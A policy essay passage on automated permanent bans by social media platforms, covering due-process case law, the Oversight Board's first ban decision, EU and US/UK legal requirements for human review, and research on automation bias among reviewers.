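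The harms are much harder to weigh when the accusation is child abuse. A wrongly accused user may lose their reputation as well as the account, while real abuse material does grave harm every time someone shares it. The platform should therefore hide the material and preserve the evidence immediately, before it tells the user anything. It must still decide whether to make the ban final. In the case of Mark, the San Francisco father, Google's procedure already required a person to confirm the software's flag, so a second look at the same pictures might have added little. Hearing his explanation that a nurse had asked for them would have helped much more, since Google could have compared it with his medical messages or asked for proof. Real abusers will invent explanations too, so the platform should check what users say, but it should still hear them out.

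### When a later hearing is enough

If Eldridge won at a later hearing, the government would pay him everything it had withheld, so he risked only an interruption in his income. People on welfare faced a similar loss, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Court had required a full hearing before a state cut off their payments, because they might otherwise lose "the very means by which to live" while they waited. The judges treated Eldridge differently because disability benefits don't depend on financial need. They also thought that medical evidence suited a written procedure, and that the cost of giving a prior hearing to everyone who asked would outweigh the benefit.

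The judges also explained that a claim to a prior hearing rests on the idea that a later hearing can't give full relief. An irreversible sanction, such as erasing an archive, meets that condition by definition.

Even Eldridge had substantial procedural protections before his payments stopped. The agency told him its reasons, summarised the evidence, allowed him to reply in writing, and would have let his representative see the whole file. A team that included a physician assessed his case, and a second agency checked the result. *Mathews* is therefore weak support for a platform that bans users before explaining why, or never explains.

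The government admitted that claimants waited 10 to 11 months for a decision after requesting a hearing, and the judges noted that more than a year passed between the end of payments and the decision. In his dissent, Justice Brennan pointed out that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that parents and children were sleeping in one bed. Back pay would not have undone those harms, so whether a loss counts as reversible can depend on how closely the decision-maker examines it.

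The parties in *Mathews* also disagreed about reversal rates, which ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on what they counted. The judges gave these figures little weight, partly because claimants could submit new medical evidence on appeal. New evidence also makes Instagram's reversal rate hard to interpret.

Prior review can be simpler than a trial. The Court had earlier ruled that a state could revoke a driving licence after a preliminary finding that the driver was probably at fault. It had also let the government dismiss an employee who had received the charges and a chance to reply, and hold the full hearing afterwards. Before a permanent ban, a platform could similarly have a person read the accusation and the user's reply and decide whether the case is strong enough. The detailed examination could wait for an appeal.

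### When software makes the decision

Citron wrote about government software, such as a Colorado benefits system that imposed illegal income limits on breast cancer patients. She argues that courts miscalculate the costs when they apply the *Mathews* test to such systems. A hearing for a schoolchild facing suspension costs about the same each time, but once an expert has found a fault in a program, fixing it for everyone else costs almost nothing.

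Suppose a platform must spend €50,000 to find out why its model mistakes a dialect for threats, and a ban would cost the user who complained €5,000. The investigation would cost more than that one user would lose, but if it prevented 500 similar bans, it would save users €2.5 million.

Citron also argues that officials can prepare for programming mistakes because they "happen all the time". She therefore rejects the excuse that nobody can provide a hearing before an unforeseeable mistake. The Supreme Court accepted that excuse when prison guards negligently lost goods that a prisoner had ordered by post. Meta can prepare for mistakes too, since it publishes an estimate of how many of its removals are wrong.

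Citron's remedies include an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, and a requirement that human reviewers explain why they relied on the computer. She would also keep software from applying rules that require discretion, such as those that let people plead extenuating circumstances. In a later article, *The Automated Administrative State*, Citron and a co-author accept that agencies will use such tools but would limit them to cases where they strengthen an agency's legitimacy.

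Language models weaken one part of this argument, because they can at least read a plea of extenuating circumstances, which the programs of 2008 could not. But they make audit trails less reliable. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed slurs to their prompts, the models' explanations changed more than their verdicts. The reason a model gives for a ban may therefore not be what produced it, so refuting that reason may not overturn the ban.

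### What campaigners ask of platforms

In 2018 a group of human rights organisations, campaigners and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, and a broader coalition revised them in 2020 and 2021. By then twelve large companies, including Meta and Google, had endorsed them. Under the revised version, platforms should notify users which post broke which clause and how the platform detected it, and users should be able to read the notice even after losing their account. Companies may make exceptions for spam, phishing and malware if their rules say so.

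Users who appeal should be able to submit new information to people who took no part in the first decision and know the relevant language and culture. The coalition also wants companies to consider faster appeals for users who may be victims of an abusive takedown scheme, and for political content during elections. No Kings might have qualified for a faster appeal on the day of its protests.

The Santa Clara Principles allow companies to suspend accounts automatically, with or without human review, if they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. The Principles don't define how high that is, so a platform could automate bans at 90% precision or at 99.9% and claim to comply either way. They guarantee a human decision only on appeal.

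The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that helped write both versions, first took a stricter line. In April 2020, when the pandemic had suddenly reduced the number of human moderators, York and McSherry (2020) called for the three conditions named in their title, *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, published in two parts in July, York and McSherry (2026) no longer call for it to be temporary. They ask under what conditions companies should use AI, and acknowledge that it can spare badly paid people from looking at horrific material.

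The first of York and McSherry's eight recommendations is that automation should help human moderators, not replace them. Taken literally, this would rule out automated permanent bans, but also TikTok's automated removal of millions of videos before anyone sees them. They probably don't mean it that strictly, since they also want people to decide appeals against automated removals. Their demand for a prompt human decision on appeal is clearer, and it would still allow a platform to ban someone before a human reviews the case.

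### The Oversight Board's first ban

In June 2026 the Oversight Board published its decision on the Instagram user who had twice shown a bullseye over a journalist's face. The journalist told the Board that he had a history of violence and had stalked her offline, and that his posts had led others to send her many threats. She had taken security measures that restricted her work and private life.

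When she first complained to people she knew at Meta, staff removed a post calling her a whore and gave the account a strike, but they missed the threats. They found the threats only after she complained again in 2025, and then banned the account and others linked to the same user. Meta also showed the Board a post with an anti-gay slur against politicians, and a photograph of a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport, with a call to deport them. Meta had restricted the account ten times in the year before the ban, including seven times for 30 days.

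The Board upheld the ban because it considered the threats credible and saw no sign that they were figurative. The threats contributed nothing to public debate, and the size of the user's following made violence more likely. He had also ignored repeated warnings. The Board concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe.

The earlier warnings support a permanent ban less than they seem to, because each of the ten restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live. The Board itself doubts that this penalty works, and Meta had never tried stopping him from posting. The Board also didn't hear from him, because Meta had referred the case and banned users can't appeal to the Board. The threats were serious enough to justify removing him from Instagram at once, but they don't show that a long suspension would have failed.

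The Board had five concerns about Meta's wider approach:

- Meta left the journalist exposed to the threats for too long.
- The delay also deprived the account holder of earlier chances to understand what he was doing wrong and change his behaviour.
- The rules on bans are scattered over several pages and partly contradict each other.
- Reviewers of the gravest cases rely on factors as broad as "user behavior and recent activity", so different reviewers could reach different results on the same facts.
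- For a grave violation, Meta has no penalty between a permanent ban and the ordinary strikes system.

The Board would prefer a significant suspension with an end date where there are mitigating factors. It also suggests a read-only mode for Instagram, in which a user can't post for a set period.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. It set out five principles for all social media companies instead:

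1. Users should have clear and comprehensive rules on permanent bans.
2. They should receive detailed reasons and information about appeals, and learn whether automation or a government request played a part.
3. Companies should share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
4. Appeals should be fair and effective, with room for users to explain themselves in writing and priority for human review in edge cases.
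5. Companies should publish detailed figures on bans.

Sharing information could protect people whose attackers move between platforms, but it could also make a wrongful ban much worse if other companies act on the same mistaken accusation.

The Board asks for less human review than many banned users would want. It says an appeal is ineffective if the same automated process receives the same inputs again, and that human review matters most where a single violation leads to a ban. But it doesn't ask for a person to approve every ban, or even to decide every appeal. It also doesn't define an edge case. If a platform sends human reviewers only the cases in which its software has low confidence, they will never see its high-confidence mistakes. The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, many of them from users who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation although they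 had never posted anything related to it. If they are right, the software may have had high confidence in some of those cases.

### Fairness to the person under attack

A procedure that is fair to the accused can be unfair to the target if it takes too long. When Eldridge asked to keep his benefits until a hearing, the government risked spending money on someone who wasn't entitled to it. If a platform leaves a threatening account open until a hearing, the person being threatened bears the risk. The third *Mathews* factor therefore has to include that person's safety as well as the platform's costs.

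The Oversight Board said that someone without friends at Meta would have had "no recourse" in the journalist's position. She needed a reviewer to see the threats the day they appeared, and someone to complain to if that reviewer got it wrong. The Santa Clara Principles provide for such an appeal when a platform leaves reported content up. Meta already accepts these complaints in the EU, though few succeed.

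Platforms also have to limit some of the accused person's traditional rights. Under *Goldberg*, people on welfare could confront the witnesses against them. But if a platform gave a stalker the name of the person who reported him, it could put that person in danger. It can usually show him the post and the rule without naming anyone, although he may guess who reported him.

A temporary hold on the account can protect the target while the platform hears the accused, but the platform needs to tell the target before it restores the account.

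### A company is not a court

The American constitutional guarantee of due process restrains governments, not private platforms. A shop can turn away a customer without a hearing, and people don't expect a book club to hold one before expelling a member. Users also agree to a platform's terms when they join. If every ban required a formal hearing, small forums would close and abusers would use the procedure to stay online.

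This is a good objection to copying court procedure, but the Supreme Court had already warned against doing that even within government. It wrote in *Mathews* that a judicial hearing is not always required or the most effective way to decide. Telling a user which post is at issue and reading their reply takes far fewer resources than a trial. Oversight Board member McConnell calls this kind of fair treatment basic customer service and thinks it is good for business.

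The moral argument for a hearing also depends more on what someone stands to lose than on who takes it away. Losing a Facebook page can end someone's livelihood, which expulsion from a book club rarely does. The Santa Clara coalition similarly addresses its most detailed expectations to the largest or most mature companies. None of this determines what a platform should prohibit, so it can keep strict rules and still apply them fairly. Platforms' legal obligations are a separate matter.

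### Can case-by-case justice govern millions of decisions?

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks the comparison with courts has misled both scholars and regulators. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), Douek describes a shift from letting individual posts override other interests to balancing interests across the whole system. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that correcting individual errors is too limited a way to govern platforms, and that lawmakers should focus on the decisions platforms make before any particular case arises. One such decision is how confident the software must be before it removes a post.

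Appeals help only the users who file them, and a platform that corrects 10,000 identical mistakes one by one may not fix what caused them. A better threshold for banning could spare more innocent users than thousands of extra reviewers would.

Kate Klonick, whose work Douek criticizes, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that scholars had always described moderation as a system. She argues that individual decisions are part of that system. She worries that presenting a focus on systems and a focus on individual decisions as alternatives could undo procedural protections that campaigners fought hard to win.

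Klonick has the stronger argument on permanent bans. Halving a platform's error rate helps users as a group, but not the people it still bans by mistake. Individual cases can also reveal systemic faults, as they did in Bangladesh. Citron's point about costs supports both sides, because a thorough investigation of one complaint can lead to a correction that protects thousands of people who never complained.

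As Douek points out, scale still limits how many cases people can review beforehand. Meta terminated 43.7 million Instagram accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025. If each review took ten minutes and each reviewer worked 900 hours in that half-year, reviewing every case before termination would take about 8,100 people. Excluding terminations under the account integrity rules, which presumably catch mostly fake accounts, leaves 6.5 million cases and requires about 1,200 reviewers. That team would be large but feasible for a company of Meta's size. Real people whose accounts Meta mistook for fake ones would still have to rely on an appeal.

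## What does the law require?

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform may let software ban an ordinary user, but it may not leave a complaint about the ban to software alone. Two other EU laws add to this minimum. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions with serious effects, and the Platform Work Directive requires a person to decide before a taxi or delivery app closes a worker's account. American federal law doesn't require human involvement at any stage.

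| Law | Before the sanction | After the sanction |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | No person required | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints; the user can then go to an outside body |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with real influence, unless an exception applies | A person on request, if the platform relies on a contract or on consent |
| Platform Work Directive | A person must decide | The company must review its decision on request |
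| US federal law | No person required | No person required |
| UK law | No person required in most cases | A person on request, if the decision was automated and significant |

### Reasons, complaints and outside bodies

Article 14 of the DSA obliges platforms to describe their moderation in their terms, including which decisions are automated and where people review them. Platforms must also enforce those terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. A permanent ban for a trivial offence could break this rule even if a person imposed it.

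Under Article 17, platforms must send a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. It must give the facts, the rule, the ways to contest the decision, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. Lawmakers evidently expected platforms to make some automated decisions, since the statement must disclose them. Platforms don't have to send a statement to users who post deceptive commercial content in bulk or whose electronic contact details they don't have.

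Camille Hanson ran her business from Portugal, so she could rely on the DSA. An accusation of fraud that doesn't identify a post is hard to call specific. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes similar notices in Germany. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, says Meta closed his Facebook account without giving a concrete reason, then closed two linked Instagram accounts. When he clicked the appeal link, a message said Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't submitted any. Meta says it gives reasons as the DSA requires.

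Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the user broke no rule, or that their conduct doesn't warrant the sanction, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. The ban stays in force while the complaint is pending. The article doesn't mention keeping the user's data, but a platform can't restore an account it has erased, so the duty to reverse a mistaken ban arguably includes a duty to preserve the account for as long as the user can complain.

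Both articles cover sanctions that a platform imposes because "information" from the user is illegal or breaks its terms. A platform could argue that they don't protect someone it bans for belonging to a group or owning a linked account. That reading would exclude some of the users who least understand what they did wrong. Those users could reply that Article 20 requires platforms to consider a complainant's conduct as well as their posts.

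If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, free or for a nominal fee. The platform must cooperate with that body in good faith, and the user can still go to court. Meta could therefore refuse Hanson a second internal review, but it had to tell her about the outside bodies.

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. Platforms must judge each case by the number of violations, their gravity, their share of everything the user posted and, if possible, the user's intention. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, expects these safeguards to prevent automated decisions. That seems optimistic, because software can count posts and estimate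 their gravity, and Article 23 doesn't require a person to judge the case.

These safeguards apply to the suspensions that Article 23 requires. A platform can set harsher penalties in its own terms, and the DSA's preamble expressly accepts this for serious crimes such as child sexual abuse. A user may therefore have a clearer right to a warning before a temporary suspension than before a permanent ban.

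The DSA exempts most small companies from its complaint and dispute rules, so it doesn't require a forum with a handful of staff to set up an appeals system.

### Does every complaint need a person?

Article 20(6), as published in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*, requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Lawyers disagree about whether this means a person must look at every complaint.

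*A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Griffin and Stallman, 2024) argues that it is enough for staff to supervise the system. It cites Recital 58, in the DSA's preamble, which calls for complaint systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used". Grammatically, "subject to human review" describes the systems, not each complaint.

Griffin and Stallman's practical argument starts with scale. In three months YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments, so the removals that users contest could alone overwhelm any realistic workforce. Overworked reviewers also tend to approve whatever the software decided. Griffin and Stallman say it would be remarkable for the DSA to rely on such people to correct millions of mistakes while having almost no rules on their pay, training or working conditions.

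Griffin and Stallman would rather have a smaller, better-paid team of experts examine representative samples of decisions. If the software kept mistaking news about terrorism for recruitment propaganda, for example, the team would identify how the two differ and use that to improve the system. They also doubt that human review protects a user's dignity when it is only a glance from a badly treated worker on another continent.

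The policy argument is persuasive, but the wording of the article supports the opposite reading, and a recital can help explain an article but can't override it. Article 20(6) applies to the decisions described in Article 20(5), which are the reasoned decisions a platform sends to each complainant. If software rejects a user's complaint while staff check a sample of other people's, the decision this user receives still seems to rest solely on automated means, even if the staff supervise the system very well.

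Other EU laws support both sides. The Copyright Directive expressly requires human review of "decisions" to remove uploaded works, so lawmakers knew how to write such a requirement explicitly. But Article 22 of the GDPR also concerns decisions based "solely" on automation, and courts applying it ask what a person contributed to the particular decision. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

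The two readings mostly lead to the same result for permanent bans, because Griffin and Stallman make an exception for people who lose all access to a platform. These users should be able to appeal to a human customer service representative and communicate with them properly, except in narrow cases such as spam and duplicate accounts. If the software was wrong, staff should also correct the training examples that contributed to the mistake.

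But this exception is a recommendation, and their reading of Article 20(6) doesn't make it compulsory. If that reading is right, a platform could let software decide every appeal against a ban and still comply with the article, as long as qualified staff supervised the system.

Scale is also a much smaller problem for bans than for comments. If each complaint took ten minutes to review, the complaints about terminated Instagram accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025 would have kept about 2,200 reviewers busy, or about 630 without those involving Meta's account integrity rules. Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's moderation workforce in 2024 at 15,000. Meta would have to find reviewers who know the right languages and have time to think, but the number of complaints alone doesn't make human review of appeals impossible.

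### The Commission's case against Meta

A human reviewer can't do much with an appeal that contains no new information. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that neither Facebook nor Instagram appeared to let users explain their appeals or attach evidence. Commission officials said they had "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms and cited the blocking of a Facebook page as a decision that was hard to appeal (heise online, *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*).

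Meta avoided a fine by promising changes. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made the promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will be able to explain their complaint in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

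This is a real improvement. Someone like Mark, the San Francisco father, could explain that a nurse had asked for the photographs and attach her message. Someone who had lost their page to hackers could prove that they owned it. But the reported changes don't settle who will read what users send. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will check the evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Her group has recorded more than 700 reports across Europe this year (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). As of October, Meta had not answered Ströbele Romero's question about whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals.

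The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case doesn't mean it has found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. It can open new proceedings but currently has none against Meta over content moderation or complaints. The case therefore ended without a ruling on how much human review Article 20(6) requires.

Three days after accepting the commitments, the Commission made another preliminary finding, that Meta does too little against scam advertisements. Among other things, the company had not done enough to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

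The DSA thus requires Meta to hear people it has wrongly accused of fraud, but the company may also face a very large fine for missing real fraudsters. Its cheapest response might be to issue more automated bans like the one Hanson received. The Commission suggests more careful remedies, including checking who is behind an advertisement and giving human reviewers better training and resources to recognise scams.

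### When is a ban an automated decision under the GDPR?

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The prohibition applies even if the person doesn't object. The article could therefore make human review mandatory before a ban, which the DSA doesn't do.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), adopted for public consultation, apply this to moderation. The EDPB says some content removals could significantly affect users, and refers to older guidance whose criteria include whether a decision has a prolonged or permanent impact or excludes someone. A permanent ban usually does both. The case for a significant effect is stronger for someone like Hanson, who earned her living through her accounts, than for someone who opened an account yesterday. Article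 22 protects people, not companies, so a firm that loses its page can't rely on it, though the person whose own account Meta closed at the same time may be able to.

Human review takes a decision outside the prohibition only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and uses them. If the reviewer "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation, the EDPB still treats the decision as solely automated. The phrase comes from a 2023 Court of Justice judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated credit scores and lenders decided whether to lend, but the Court held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. By the same logic, if a moderator approves nearly every ban a model proposes after a few seconds with each, the bans may count in law as solely automated decisions.

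A platform can still automate a significant decision under one of three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the user;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the user's rights;
- the user has explicitly consented.

The contract exception is the most promising for platforms. They can argue that nobody could run a service with billions of users if a person had to approve each ban. In older guidance, EU privacy regulators accept a similar argument for an employer sifting tens of thousands of job applications. But the argument is stronger for banning masses of fake accounts than for banning an established shop's page, which a person could check. The consent exception is harder to use, because clicking "I agree" on a long set of terms is hardly explicit consent to a ban by software.

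The EDPB seems to accept that the DSA authorizes automated decisions on reports of illegal content. It doesn't clearly extend this to bans that a platform imposes on its own initiative when users break its terms. Many bans, including those for strikes, are of this kind.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, platforms that rely on a contract or consent to justify fully automated bans must let the user obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A person must therefore review the ban either before it is imposed or, if the user asks, afterwards. The EDPB says users can exercise these rights as well as use the DSA's complaint system.

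In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. That would remove the best objection to automated bans of long-standing users.

EU governments seem less keen to change Article 22. Their first compromise draft dropped the changes to it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. The governments agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists the position's main changes to the GDPR and doesn't mention Article 22. Final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament also has a position, so the existing article still applies.

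### The drivers whom Uber deactivated

Courts have considered how Article 22 applies to ride-hailing drivers who lost their accounts. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said its employees had reviewed the cases. A court in Amsterdam accepted that claim in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber had not shown that its employees had any real influence on the outcome. It called their involvement little more than a symbolic act and therefore treated the bans as automated.

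The court ordered Uber to explain how it reached the decisions. In October 2023 another Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not given two drivers enough information and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. The drivers had won an important principle, but it mainly got them an explanation, years after they had lost the work.

Losing access to Uber means losing income, so these rulings don't automatically cover someone who used Facebook to share holiday photos. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court went further in a case against X, which had temporarily made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology expert, harder to find. The court treated this as a significant automated decision because he used the account for his work, and ordered X to explain it. If reduced visibility can be significant for a professional user, a permanent ban should be too.

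### A person must decide for platform workers

The EU went further for platform workers in 2024. Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies directly, so in a country that missed the deadline, a courier may not yet be able to enforce the rule against a delivery app.

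The worker also has a right to written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If they ask for a review, the company has two weeks to reply. The company must correct a decision that violated the worker's rights or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it. The DSA lets users claim compensation too, but they must show that the platform broke the DSA, and a platform can follow every procedure and still ban the wrong person.

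The Directive covers companies that organise paid work at a customer's request, such as a ride or a delivery. Hanson would almost certainly not qualify, because she found her own students through Instagram and Meta didn't organise her lessons, though she may have depended on her account as much as a driver does. A courier therefore has a right to a human decision before losing an account, while a shopkeeper or a journalist has to wait for the appeal to get one.

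Part of this difference is justified, because delivery apps know who their workers are and don't have to remove tens of millions of fake accounts every six months. Requiring a person to approve every Instagram ban would also protect spammers. But this doesn't justify giving established users who earn their living on a platform less protection than couriers, since Meta could identify many of these users from their history and business tools.

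The Directive may also be too strict because, read literally, it prevents software from suspending a driver even for an hour after a passenger reports an assault at night. A company would need staff on duty at all times. A general rule for social media could require a human to decide on terminations, as the Directive does, but still allow automated holds. The Uber case shows that such a rule achieves little if the "human being" only confirms what the software has decided.

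### The United States and Britain

An American user who loses an account usually has no good legal claim. The constitutional guarantees of free speech and due process bind only the government, and courts have held that companies such as YouTube are not part of it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts for its main feeds as the platform's own expression, which the First Amendment protects, much like a newspaper's choice of articles. The case concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted moderation and required platforms to explain their removals. The Court sent both laws back to lower courts without a final ruling on whether they were valid, but its reasoning makes it hard for a state to require a platform to readmit a user.

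Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also gives platforms immunity, because Congress wanted websites to be able to remove offensive material without being sued. Courts have applied the law to bans too. When Twitter permanently banned the Canadian writer Meghan Murphy over posts about transgender people, she argued that it had broken its promises to users. A California appeals court rejected her claims in 2021, largely because of Section 230. Some other courts have let users sue over a specific promise, but platforms' terms usually reserve broad rights to close accounts and limit what users can recover.

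Supporters of this approach argue that immunity protects small forums and also helps people under attack, because a platform can remove their attackers without fear of a lawsuit. Supporters also have reason to distrust officials with power over moderation, who may use rules about fair procedure to protect their political allies. These arguments are strong against letting courts decide who may post, but weaker against requiring a large company to give reasons and have a person read an appeal. American users currently depend on what platforms choose to offer and, as Hanson did, on whether a newspaper takes an interest.

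British law falls between the two. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to have a complaints procedure for users banned over content the platform considers illegal. It also provides for a duty on the largest services to ban users only in line with their own terms. Neither rule requires a person to make the decision.

British data protection law used to contain the same Article 22 as the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with rules that generally allow significant automated decisions, with tighter limits if they rely on sensitive data such as a person's health or political opinions. The company must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and have a human intervene if they ask. A British user can therefore demand human review of an automated ban, but usually only after losing the account.

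## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

A right to human review helps users only if the reviewers find mistakes. In Michigan, reviewers found some but missed many. The state used a computer system called MIDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud, and it began taking money from people's wages and tax refunds if they didn't answer an automated questionnaire. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, report that a later audit found errors in 93% of the fraud findings the system made on its own and 44% of those a person had also reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed, so human review may not explain all of the improvement.

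### What is the reviewer there to do?

Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, criticize lawmakers for often requiring a "human in the loop" without deciding what role that person should play. Of the nine possible roles they describe, five matter most for permanent bans. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each case can do little in any of those five.

| Role | What it takes | What ten seconds allow |
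|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Noticing that the software has the facts or the context wrong, or is biased against a group | Catching mistakes that are visible in the post itself |
| Justifying the decision | Understanding the reasons well enough to explain them | Repeating the software's reason |
| Respecting the user's dignity | Treating the user as a person, at least by hearing their side | A glance that the user never learns about |
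| Taking responsibility | Power, information, judgment and time | Taking the blame |
| Linking the system to the user | Talking to the user and passing on what they say | Nothing, because the two have no contact |

A human reviewer could have seen in ten seconds that a bird photography group wasn't posting nudity, but a review that short wouldn't have helped Mark, the San Francisco father, because his explanation wasn't visible in the photographs.

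Some people hold that a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it, so even a cursory review has some value. Crootof and colleagues find it easier to defend the weaker view that the person matters because they consider the user's circumstances or let the user contest the decision.

A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each case decides almost 2,900 bans in an eight-hour day. A company might try to hold that person responsible for each of them, but that would be unfair. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a worker who takes the blame when a system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash, and so shields the people who designed and bought the system.

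A quick check can still slow the system down, which is another of the nine roles. If a bug made the software propose ten times as many bans as usual, the cases would pile up for review and someone would notice before most of the bans took effect.

### How readily people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. The strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

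In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues studied a task close to moderation. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a mock social media feed and choose the legal provision each post broke. One group had no AI help, another saw a single AI recommendation with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with AI help got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

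When the advice was wrong, only 46% of the people who saw a single recommendation chose the right provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When the advice was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. People in both groups took their time, with a median of well over three minutes.

The results suggest that a platform could easily choose the wrong design if it judges its reviewers by average accuracy. If its AI gives wrong advice in 5% of cases, average accuracy is 84.7% with the single recommendation and 81.6% with the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments do better only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in seven. Below that error rate, the platform would choose the single recommendation, even though it makes reviewers miss more of the AI's mistakes and the platform has reviewers to catch them.

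The participants were not trained moderators. The posts on which they got advice were illegal, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have protected an innocent user. Seeing both sides didn't make them more lenient. When the AI suggested too broad an offence, more than 80% in each group chose a severe sanction.

People correct fewer mistakes when correcting takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. If a moderator can approve a ban with one click but has to write a justification to reject it, some innocent users will probably lose their accounts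 simply because rejecting a ban takes more work.

Experienced reviewers catch more of a machine's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. The test was harsher than ordinary practice, because the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and then got 12 of the next 40 wrong on purpose.

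Other experts have done better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. A contract moderator with a quota may be more like the online participants than the experts.

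Showing reviewers the AI's evidence without its verdict may be safer. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw only the evidence an AI had found were right 79.3% of the time on claims the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without it. On claims the AI had judged incorrectly, they were right 64.0% of the time with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did not make them less accurate. By contrast, participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) saw a model's two best answers to questions where it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right, but still did so 61% of the time when it was wrong.

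Overworked reviewers can miss mistakes even without a machine to defer to. In Los Angeles, court attorneys check requests for judgments against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit over a debt. They have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 such requests. The court had rejected none of them, but six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The debtors weren't there to point out the defects, and a banned user can't point out mistakes either if the platform reviews the ban without asking for their side.

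The same researchers then built an AI assistant that quotes the passage behind each recommendation, and tested it with 66 law students who had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were faster and more accurate than those without it. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some. Automation bias is therefore not a reason to give up on human review, but a platform that wants similar results has to give its reviewers similar time and evidence.

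### Can human oversight make things worse?

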